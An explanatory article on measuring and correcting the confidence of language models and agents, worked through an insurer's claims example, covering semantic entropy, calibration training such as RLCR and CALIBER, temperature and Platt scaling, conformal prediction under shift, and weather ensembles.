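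Some models, however, seem to have memorized the life tables. An LLM judge found strong signs of memorization in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But the two Claude reasoning models showed almost none, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's. The reasoning models' advantage therefore looks real, though the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the two groups, such as size.

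All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. Dai and Wang's results for GPT-5.2 are more recent but cover only multiple-choice questions, and the public reports on newer models that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked don't provide the missing results. The insurer shouldn't assume that its current model has the same errors as these older ones, but it should check for the same pattern, because lowering every stated probability by 9 points would make the underconfidence on easy claims worse.

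### Agreement among repeated answers

Another option is to submit the same claim ten times with random sampling switched on and count how many answers agree. If eight of the ten approve the claim, the confidence in approval is 80%. For free text, something has to decide which answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. With $x$ for the prompt, $s$ for an answer and $C$ for a group of answers with the same meaning, they compute

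$$p(C\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C}p(s\mid x)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{C}p(C\mid x)\,\ln p(C\mid x)$$

The semantic entropy SE is zero if all answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. For the water damage example it is 0.56, because one group of answers has 75% of the probability and the other has 25%. Applying the same formula to the four separate wordings gives 1.35, most of which comes from paraphrase. An operator who can't see token probabilities can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead. Semantic entropy is useful for ranking claims by how much the model's answers vary in meaning, but 0.56 isn't a probability of error, and converting it into one requires labelled cases.

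In Zollo and colleagues' comparison, agreement among 100 answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any other method, but generating that many answers takes a lot of computation. Even ten answers per claim would mean generating 10,000 a day for the insurer, and the agreement rate would still have a standard error of about 13 points if the true rate is 80%. With 100 answers per claim, the standard error falls to 4 points.

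Zollo and colleagues found a way to avoid most of this repeated sampling. Checking whether a second answer agrees with the first reveals little about a single claim. But pairs of answers from hundreds of claims can train a predictor of how often the model would repeat its answer, just as tossing many similar coins once each reveals their average bias. The version trained on two answers per question reached an ECE of 0.083 and needed only one answer per question after training.

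Agreement between runs is a poor measure of confidence when the model makes the same mistake every time. If nobody has given the model the new gutter clause, it may approve every blocked-gutter claim in all ten runs, and the insurer would record 100% confidence in a wrong decision. Predictors trained on agreement have the same problem. Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the figures from these predictors become calibrated to the agreement rate. The gap between how often the runs agree and how often the model is right remains, and more samples cannot reveal it.

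### Predictors trained on past results

The insurer eventually learns which decisions were right, so it can train a predictor directly on those outcomes. The predictor can take as inputs the model's activations, the thousands of numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Zollo and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each response and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They used 200 labelled questions to fit the weights and another 200 to correct the resulting probabilities, and this method had the lowest ECE in their comparison. The insurer's audits would supply 400 labels in eight days.

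Only operators who host a model can read its activations, but others have a fairly good substitute. Zollo and colleagues passed the question and response through a small open model and used that model's activations instead. When both versions were trained on agreement, the AUROC was 0.705 with the substitute and 0.708 with the original model's activations.

A predictor can also work without the model's answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes predictors that use features of the task to estimate, before a system runs, whether it will succeed. The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a simple formula with one input predicts the performance of each well. Others fail in no obvious pattern. The paper argues that the predictable systems are preferable,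 other things being equal.

For the insurer, such a predictor might use the claim type, the amount and the number of documents. It could learn that the model gets 95% of car claims and 70% of roof claims right, and send roof claims to staff before the insurer pays for a model response. It can't distinguish a well-argued decision on a roof claim from a careless one. Any trained predictor also depends on new claims resembling those it was trained on. When Zollo and colleagues trained their two-answer predictor on one set of general-knowledge questions and tested it on another, its ECE was 0.157, compared with 0.119 when training and test questions came from the same set.

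### How training changes confidence

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report found that the base model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were close to its actual accuracy. They were noticeably further off after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, also systematically breaks the calibration of base models when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers.

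Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of the problem on grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance $q$ of being right then has an expected score of $q$, which is always better than zero, so a developer who trains for high scores trains a model to guess. They suggest announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

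$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, if } q>t$$

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *CALIBER* of what happens when training rewards only right answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems from the same collection rose from 76% to 79% for the smaller model and from 75% to 83% for the larger one, but the AUROC of their stated confidence fell to 0.50 and 0.53. The smaller model ended with an ECE of 0.211 and an error rate of 21.1%. A model with that error rate would have the same ECE if it stated 100% confidence in every answer, so training had apparently left the smaller model's confidence almost constant and close to certainty.

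### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R=c-(p-c)^2$$

The reward needs both terms. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers and stating 0%. With both, a model whose answer has a chance $q$ of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating $p=q$, which yields $q-q(1-q)=q^2$. This increases with $q$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

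CALIBER asks for two probabilities. The model states one before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Several attempts at the same question supply the training targets. The first probability is scored against the share of attempts that succeed, because at that point the model has only the question to go on. The second is scored against the correctness of the particular answer. Finlay and colleagues re-ran simplified versions of several earlier methods, including RLCR, in the same set-up. The table gives the ECE of the final stated confidence, with the 7-billion model first and the 30-billion model second:

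| Training | Mathematics (in domain) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format only | 0.208 / 0.137 | 0.419 / 0.248 | 0.276 / 0.298 | 0.720 / 0.887 |
| Correctness reward | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.789 / 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.092 / 0.029 | 0.149 / 0.130 | 0.161 / 0.144 | 0.546 / 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.022 | 0.093 / 0.025 | 0.082 / 0.111 | 0.296 / 0.399 |

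The improvement carried over to subjects the training didn't cover, such as the difficult science questions in GPQA. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was at most 1.6 points lower than with the correctness reward. The in-domain figures are probably slightly optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best training checkpoint using the same problems on which they reported results.

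CALIBER looks worse on the hardest questions when its scores are compared with the base rate. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, both models were right only about 5% of the time. Always stating 5% would give a Brier score of about 0.05, while CALIBER scored 0.163 and 0.214. On GPQA, the smaller model scored 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 from its base rate, and the larger one beat its base rate by about 16%. An operator would need labels to know those base rates. Still, a low ECE on familiar questions doesn't guarantee reliable confidence figures on unfamiliar ones, even with this training.

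The reasoning changed the smaller model's confidence only modestly on these outside subjects. Its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points for right answers and fell by an average of 3.6 for wrong ones between the first estimate and the second. The first estimate may be useful on its own, because an insurer could use it to pass a claim to staff before paying for a long chain of reasoning.

Training a model to state better probabilities can also make its token probabilities a worse guide to success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way in three text-based environments. Before training, the concentration of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, in two of the three environments, the token probabilities tended to be more concentrated at steps that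 led to failure than at steps that led to success, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. An insurer that relies on token probabilities therefore needs to retest them whenever the model changes.

### Confidence in a whole task

Many deployed systems are agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps. An insurer's claims agent might open the file, request a police report, check the policy and issue a payment. The insurer wants the probability that the whole task succeeds. If ten steps must all go right and each has an independent 98% chance, the task succeeds only 82% of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that ordinary ECE suits such tasks badly because one failed step can ruin the outcome. It tests three ways of combining step confidences, taking the last, the average or the lowest. All three give 98% for the ten-step task, so an operator should check any combined figure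 against the outcomes of whole tasks.

Predictors trained on whole runs do not need a combining rule. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token probabilities from every step of a run, whereas earlier methods typically used only the final action. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compares that method with predictors that use activations, on three small open coding models and three kinds of programming task. A single average of the token probabilities gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70, the step-by-step method between 0.58 and 0.80, and activations at the points where the agent chose an action between 0.65 and 0.84.

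One of their results shows again why ECE shouldn't be used alone. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python tasks, the single average had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002, but its Brier score of 0.230 was no better than the base rate's 0.229. The activation predictor had a worse ECE, 0.040, but its Brier score of 0.179 was about 22% lower than the base rate's. These predictors use the finished run, so they can help staff choose which completed tasks to check, but staff can't use them to stop a bad run halfway.

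Stopping a run early requires a probability at every step. Hathidara trained a model to state one each time it acted, and scored each probability against the run's eventual outcome. In a simulated household environment called ALFWorld, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. But much of the model's apparent ability to predict success came from simpler cues. In a related test on recorded runs, the step number and output length alone predicted success with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, and matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. Comparing attempts at the same task in ALFWorld showed that the model was much better at recognizing tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one. Its confidence would therefore help the insurer more in deciding which claims to give the agent than in deciding when to interrupt it.

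An operator might also train a predictor on its current agent's runs and keep using it after switching to another agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested this on 4,989 recorded runs by ten agents on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The predictor uses the actions and feedback so far, and ends a run once its confidence in either success or failure reaches 95%. Cao trained it on nine agents' runs and applied it to the tenth's, repeating this so that each agent was left out of training once.

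Averaged over all ten agents, confidence in success was only 2 points too high. For gpt-5-mini it was 19 points too high, since only 78% of the runs that the predictor marked as successes had succeeded. Some of that gap could reflect a different base rate, so Cao adjusted for each agent's true success rate, which an operator wouldn't know in advance. This left gaps of about 14 points for gpt-5-mini and 11 points for predictions that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Both persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold. Differences between most pairs of agents were small and fell short of the limit set beforehand for calling the problem widespread.

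Cao couldn't reproduce either error on a second benchmark, TerminalBench. The predictor's confidence never rose high enough to predict success for gpt-5-mini, and it produced only 45 failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6, too few to tell whether the error recurred. The evidence for large errors therefore comes from two agents on one benchmark. Still, it shows that a good average over past agents can hide a large error on the next one. An insurer that changes its agent would need labelled runs from the new agent to find out whether its old predictor is off by 2 points or by 14.

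## Correcting confidence after training

When labels show that a model's probabilities are too high or too low, the insurer can recalibrate them without changing the model. It uses a set of labelled claims to fit a function that corrects the probabilities, then applies that function to the model's probability for each new claim. The standard recalibration methods differ mainly in how flexible the function is.

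### Temperature scaling

The simplest function has one adjustable number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared it with more elaborate corrections on image and document classifiers and found it "surprisingly effective" on most datasets. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a decision is right, it converts the stated probability $p$ into log-odds, divides by a temperature $T$, and converts back:

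$$z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad q=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right),\quad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability closer to 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves it further away. The insurer uses the same arithmetic as sampling temperature but applies it after the model has answered, so no decision changes.

In the insurer's table, claims with a stated probability of 0.98 were right 95% of the time. The log-odds of 0.98 are 3.89 and those of 0.95 are 2.94, so a temperature of $3.89/2.94\approx1.32$ removes this 3-point overconfidence. But the same temperature applies to the claims at 0.70, which were already calibrated. It reduces their log-odds from 0.85 to 0.64 and their stated probability to about 0.655, which makes them underconfident by 4.5 points.

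In practice the insurer would use software to find the temperature that gives the best log score on the labelled claims. With all 1,000 labels that temperature is about 1.30, a compromise that turns 0.98 into 0.952 and 0.70 into 0.657. The log score improves from 0.294 to 0.282, which is 93% of the improvement that a perfect correction would bring. Temperature scaling achieves this much here because the log score penalizes the confident errors so heavily.

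Guo and colleagues suggest why a single temperature often corrects confidence so well. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training log score further only by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on the same images got worse. If training raises confidence in much the same way on all inputs, a single temperature can lower it again. This works less well for a model with the hard-easy effect, because any temperature that reduces overconfidence on hard questions worsens underconfidence on easy ones.

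### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), the two most popular corrections are Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a multiplier and a shift:

$$q=\sigma(az+b)$$

With $a=0.689$ and $b=0.264$, the formula lowers 0.98 to 0.95 and leaves 0.70 unchanged. Two parameters can always fit two groups, so this is little evidence that the formula works for other groups. If the model also gave some claims 0.90, the formula would lower that to 0.855, whether or not those claims needed correcting.

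The shift $b$ is useful when outcome frequencies change. If fraud rises from 2% to 6% of claims and nothing else changes, the correct log-odds of fraud rise by 1.14 for every claim. Platt scaling can make that correction exactly, with $a=1$ and $b=1.14$, which turns a 50% chance of fraud into 76%. Temperature scaling cannot, because it leaves 50% unchanged at any temperature.

Isotonic regression, which Dimitriadis and colleagues use for their reliability diagrams, fits a step function that never decreases. The height of each step is the share of claims on it that were right. The method can therefore correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more labels because each step is estimated only from its own claims. The top step is the riskiest. If the ten claims with the highest stated probabilities all turned out right, the method would assign 100% to similar claims in future, and the first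 error among them would make the average log score infinite.

All these methods use only the stated probability, so they can't separate cases that the model gave the same probability. For the model that gave every claim 90%, any of the three could lower that to 82.5%, its average accuracy after the hailstorm, but 82.5% would still be too low for car claims and too high for roof claims. The insurer would have to fit a separate correction for each claim type, using labeled claims of that type.

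Even the one-number correction is imprecise when fitted on few labels. With 1,000 labels, the fitted temperature has a standard error of about 0.07. With the 50 labels from a single day's audit, the range within one standard error of 1.30 is from about 1.05, which would barely change the model's probabilities, to 1.7, which would lower a probability of 0.98 to 0.91. The insurer should pool several weeks of audits before fitting any correction, and should fit it on claims that were not used to train the model.

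### When the new cases differ

Guo and colleagues assume that the claims used for fitting come from the same distribution as later ones. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, show how badly temperature scaling can do without that assumption. They fitted a temperature for a version of Llama 3.1 on two kinds of data and tested both on the same multiple-choice questions. Fitted on similar questions, it was 2.18. Fitted on a general collection of instructions and responses, it was 0.53, which made an overconfident model more confident still. (Applied to the insurer's 0.98, the first temperature would give 0.86 and the second 0.999.)

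Their alternative, CALM, changes the model itself. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift, instead of one temperature for all, and trains on two levels. The lower level fine-tunes the model, with those adjustments applied, to predict the right answers in the training data. The upper level tunes the adjustments to spread the model's probabilities as widely as possible on other questions, which need no labels. The lower level limits this spreading, because a model that gave every answer the same probability would fit the training data badly.

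The table gives the ECE on multiple-choice questions for four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues fitted the "shifted" correction on the general instructions and the "matched" correction on similar multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, shifted | CALM, shifted | Temperature, matched | CALM, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
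| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Under shift, CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models, but some of that lead is uncertain. Mistral's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, and over three repeated training runs its ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121. Llama's results varied almost as much. Jin and colleagues also seem to have chosen each model's learning rates using the same ECE figures they report, which would make CALM look better than it is. In a second test, they trained on one set of open-ended questions and tested on another. CALM reduced the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, although OLMo 2's error did not fall.

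CALM also only lowers confidence. That suits these four models, which Jin and colleagues chose because they were poorly calibrated after post-training, but it would worsen the calibration of a model that is underconfident on easy claims.

In the fourth results column, which is the most useful one for the insurer, a temperature fitted on the right kind of question had the lowest ECE for every model. Fitting it took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours on one graphics processor. Temperature scaling also works on a rented model if the provider returns probabilities. If the insurer can get labels for the claims it now receives, it should spend its money on those labels first. CALM makes more sense for an operator who hosts a model and has to use it on new kinds of cases before any labels exist.

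Another group, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), corrects confidence during training. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, they found that calibration was best early in training or fine-tuning and then worsened, while accuracy rose only marginally. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the early model and penalizes the later model for moving too far from the frozen copy's probabilities. Like CALM, it needs access to the model's weights.

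### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction doesn't correct the probability at all. It returns a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the true one, a share known as coverage. Suppose the model has to name the cause of some water damage and the insurer wants 90% coverage. Split conformal prediction, the commonest version, works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 claims whose true causes are known and which played no part in training.
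2. Give each claim a score for how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the true cause.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new claim, return every cause whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every cause with a probability of at least 20%. A model that gives 62% to a burst pipe, 25% to a roof leak, 9% to an appliance and 4% to flooding would return the burst pipe and the roof leak. It would return one cause for a clearer claim and might return none for a very unclear one.

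The coverage follows from ranking the new claim's score together with the other 99. If the new claim is no different in kind from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, apart from ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true cause. In general, with $n$ held-out claims and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. For 90% coverage with fewer than nine held-out claims, that rank is higher than $n$, so the method has to return every possible answer.

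The argument holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are uncalibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets. It requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 100 claims would not change the probability of seeing those scores in that order. A hailstorm or a new gutter clause breaks this condition, because the new claim no longer resembles the old ones.

The 90% is also an average over possible samples of held-out claims and over kinds of claim. With any particular sample of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 points. Before the storm, when there were four car claims for each roof claim, the sets could contain the true cause for 95% of car claims and only 70% of roof claims and still meet the target. The insurer can compute a separate threshold for each claim type, as with recalibration, but the sets may still contain the true cause much less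 often for roof claims with unusual causes than for roof claims on average.

### When the model's settings change

Exchangeability can fail even if the claims stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, took eight small open models and changed only how the models ran, combining three number formats with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 to get twelve configurations. Two of the formats quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. In the main test, the deployed model always ran in the most compressed format, nf4, at temperature 0.5. The threshold came either from that configuration ("matched") or from one of the other eleven.

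The target was 0.90. The table averages the eight models, with the set sizes and the MobileActions row worked out from the per-model results:

| Dataset | Matched coverage | Average of 11 mismatches | Worst mismatch | Answers per matched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 | 2.0 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 | 1.6 |
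| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 1.0 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options each. On this set, a setting unrelated to the questions raised the miss rate from 10% to 36% on average and 49% at worst. Average coverage barely changed on MobileActions, where the model must pick the right function for each request to a phone.

Doula and Mühlhäuser describe this difference without explaining it, but the last column suggests a reason. On MMLU-Pro the models needed seven options to include the right one 90% of the time, so the right option was often far below the model's favourite. Lowering the temperature makes such options less likely. For one-token answers, going from temperature 2 to 0.5 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the fourth power, so an option half as likely as the favourite becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Suppose the threshold set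 at temperature 2 admits options with a probability of at least 8%. An option at 8% is included, but if another option has 16%, the first falls to at most about 6% at temperature 0.5 and is excluded. On MobileActions, when the set contained the right answer, that answer was nearly always the favourite. A lower temperature makes a favourite more likely, so it stays in the set.

This explanation is an inference, though the four datasets fall in the order it predicts. The direction of the error also varies. For Qwen2.5-7B, mismatched thresholds raised average coverage on MobileActions from 0.902 to 0.939.

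The averages in the table mix the effects of number format and temperature, and nine of the eleven mismatched thresholds came from a different temperature. An insurer that rents a model may not be able to change its temperature, but the provider could change the number format without telling anyone. The average of 0.639 therefore doesn't describe that insurer's risk. Doula and Mühlhäuser report the relevant results, for pairs of configurations that differ only in number format, separately for each model and dataset.

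An operator who controls the server can compute a threshold for every configuration the server might use and apply the largest. On MMLU-Pro this restored coverage to about 0.90 or more for every model and increased the average set from 7.1 options to 7.5. Even the matched sets are of little use there, because the average question has about 9.5 options and a set of seven rules out only two or three.

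### Adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Fixed thresholds assume that the future resembles the past. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption and adjust the threshold after every outcome. Let $\alpha$ be the miss rate the insurer wants, and $\alpha_t$ the rate it uses to set the threshold for case $t$. After the outcome arrives,

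$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss moves $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.091, and a hit moves it to 0.101. With 99 held-out scores, the miss raises the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 91st, so the next set is a little larger. Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate at one in ten.

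A larger step adapts faster but makes the sets swing between too large and too small. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed $\alpha_t$, coverage drifted far from 90% for some stocks, and the intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage on the stocks they plotted stayed within the range that chance would produce. They picked the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive rule performed well on all 12.

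Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of cases whatever, the observed miss rate after $N$ outcomes satisfies

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma N}$$

For the insurer's settings, the right-hand side is $91/N$, so the miss rate could still be off by up to 9 points after 1,000 outcomes and up to 0.9 points after 10,000. The proof is to add up all the updates, which gives $\alpha_{N+1}-\alpha_1$. Since $\alpha_t$ can never move more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1, the total error has a limit that doesn't grow with $N$.

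When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the method returns every possible answer. Such a set can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises back towards that range, but this also means that useless sets can satisfy the guarantee. Suppose the model's estimates of repair costs are so bad that every finite interval misses. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.0005, the next interval misses and $\alpha_t$ drops to −0.0085. The method then returns nine intervals that run from minus infinity to infinity. All nine contain the cost, so $\alpha_t$ climbs back to 0.0005 and the cycle repeats. Coverage is exactly 90%, but none of the intervals is useful to the insurer. An operator therefore has to report the size of the sets next to their coverage.

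*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one, because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. Coverage could be 92% in eleven months and 68% in the month of the hailstorm and still average 90%.

### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had already proved a stronger guarantee in 1998. They showed that a forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no events, even if an opponent who knows the forecasting method chooses the events.

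The forecaster has to use some randomness. If its method is deterministic, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and keep the forecasts wrong by preventing the event whenever the forecast is 50% or more and making it happen whenever the forecast is lower. Foster and Vohra's forecaster draws each forecast at random, with probabilities that depend on its past errors. The opponent knows these probabilities but not the result of the draw, so it can't keep the forecasts wrong.

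Their result covers every stated probability, so events given a 30% chance, for example, happen 30% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference controls only one overall miss rate. It needs no randomness because it can always fall back on a prediction set that contains every possible outcome.

Neither method requires any knowledge of the events. Corrected probabilities can therefore pass every calibration test without showing that the model understands claims, so the insurer still needs to measure resolution.

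### What late labels do

Both results rely on learning each outcome before the next forecast. The insurer waits 30 days for each outcome and makes another 30,000 decisions in that time. Suppose it updates $\alpha_t$ with each label as it arrives, with $\gamma=0.01$, and the gutter clause raises the miss rate from 10% to 20% overnight. The first affected labels arrive 30 days later. Each then lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.001 on average, and after about 100 labels the method starts to return every answer. But the labels that arrive over the next month are for sets made before then, so $\alpha_t$ keeps falling, to about −30. It takes another month of hits to bring it back to zero, so the 10-point increase in the miss rate leads to two months of sets that are useless because they contain every answer.

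Researchers have found ways to keep the guarantee, but they have large drawbacks when the delay is this long. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that its version of the guarantee still holds when labels arrive up to $D$ rounds late, but with constants that grow by a factor of $D$. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) splits the stream among separate copies of its algorithm, so that each copy receives the label for one case before it handles the next. The insurer would need 30,000 copies, each handling one claim every 30 days.

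It could instead update once a day, using that day's average miss rate. The delay would then be only 30 rounds, and $\alpha_t$ would be far more stable, falling only from 0.1 to 0.07 after a month of 20% misses. But even without any delay, the guarantee for 365 daily updates allows a gap of 25 points, so it is almost useless for the first year.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the delay matters less than whether the old outcomes are still informative about the current case. Labels that are 30 days old can be used to track a slow rise in repair costs. But if a hailstorm brings a week of unusual claims, using those labels would not enlarge the prediction sets until three weeks after the last of those claims.

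A better option is for the insurer to update $\alpha_t$ only on the 50 randomly audited claims, because staff know the true answers for those on the same day. With $\gamma=0.01$, a miss rate of 20% would lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to about 0.05 in the first day, while chance would normally move it only about 0.02 in either direction. Because the sample is random, coverage on the other 950 claims should be about the same on average. But only one claim in five is for a roof, so the day's audits would include only about ten roof claims, and a separate threshold for them would adapt five times more slowly.

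## Combining several models or forecasts

Recalibration corrects the confidence of a single model. An operator can also run several models, or one model from several starting points, and treat differences in their answers as a sign of uncertainty. Weather services have done this since 1992, and they have tests for whether the differences are the right size.

### How a weather ensemble works

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which always contains small errors that grow over the following days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore runs its physical model, the IFS, 50 times from slightly different starting states and adds random disturbances to the model itself. If 30 of the 50 runs, or members, predict more than a centimetre of rain tomorrow, the ensemble gives that event a probability of 60%.

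The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of its members, and it should match the size of the forecast's errors. In a calibrated ensemble, the true weather behaves like one more member. If the truth $y$ and the $M$ members all vary around the same mean with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the members, $\bar x$, has an expected squared error of

$$E\left[(\bar x-y)^2\right]=\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

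With 50 members, the typical error should exceed the spread by only about 1%. After correcting for this difference, forecasters divide the spread by the error to get the spread–skill ratio. A ratio below 1 suggests that the members are too alike and the forecast is overconfident.

A rank histogram gives more detail. For each forecast, forecasters sort the 50 members and count how many lie below the true value. Over many forecasts, each of the 51 possible ranks should occur about 2% of the time. If the truth falls outside all the members too often, the histogram is U-shaped and the spread looks too small. A dome shape suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests that the members are consistently too high or too low. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the two outermost ranks together held 4.6% to 5.2% of cases in forecasts ten days ahead, close to the 4% expected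 of a calibrated ensemble.

Both tests can suggest that an ensemble needs more spread when it needs less. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes such forecasts, which had a U-shaped histogram and a spread smaller than their error. Suppose, for example, that the predictable part of a day's departure from normal temperature has a standard deviation of 2.8 °C and the unpredictable part 1 °C, and an ensemble doubles both. Its spread is 2 °C and its typical error about 3 °C. Widening the spread to 3 °C would make the two match, but the ensemble would still double the predictable part. Halving every forecast departure from normal would reduce both the spread and the error to 1 °C.

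Nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, also called EMOS, can make that correction. It uses past forecasts and outcomes to fit a normal distribution with four coefficients, where $S^2$ is the variance of the members:

$$y\sim\mathcal N\left(a+b\,\bar x,\;\; c+d\,S^2\right)$$

In the temperature example the right values are $a=0$, $b=0.5$, $c=0$ and $d=0.25$. Ordinary regression would give every day the same uncertainty, but the term $dS^2$ makes it larger when the members disagree. An insurer with repair-cost estimates from five models could fit the same formula to its labelled claims. If $d$ came out near zero, disagreement between the models would carry no information about the size of the error. (The normal distribution suits temperature, and perhaps the logarithm of a repair cost. Rain needs another one, because it is often exactly zero.)

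### ECMWF's AI ensemble

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF (2025) put a 51-member AI ensemble called AIFS ENS into operation alongside the IFS. Its network learned from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, and it extends the forecast to 15 days by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

The members differ partly because they start from the perturbed states prepared for the IFS. According to ECMWF's *Capturing uncertainty in forecasts based on AI*, written before the launch, those states provide about half the desired uncertainty. For the rest, the software adds random noise to the network's internal layers, and training determines how that noise affects the forecast.

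Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, explain why the training objective matters. Most early AI ensembles combined networks trained to minimize squared error, and their spread tended to be too small. Squared error rewards blurring. If a storm could hit either of two places, the safest forecast is a weak storm over both, and members that all blur in this way look alike. AIFS ENS was instead trained on a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for quantities such as temperature:

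$$\text{CRPS}=\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}|x_j-x_k|$$

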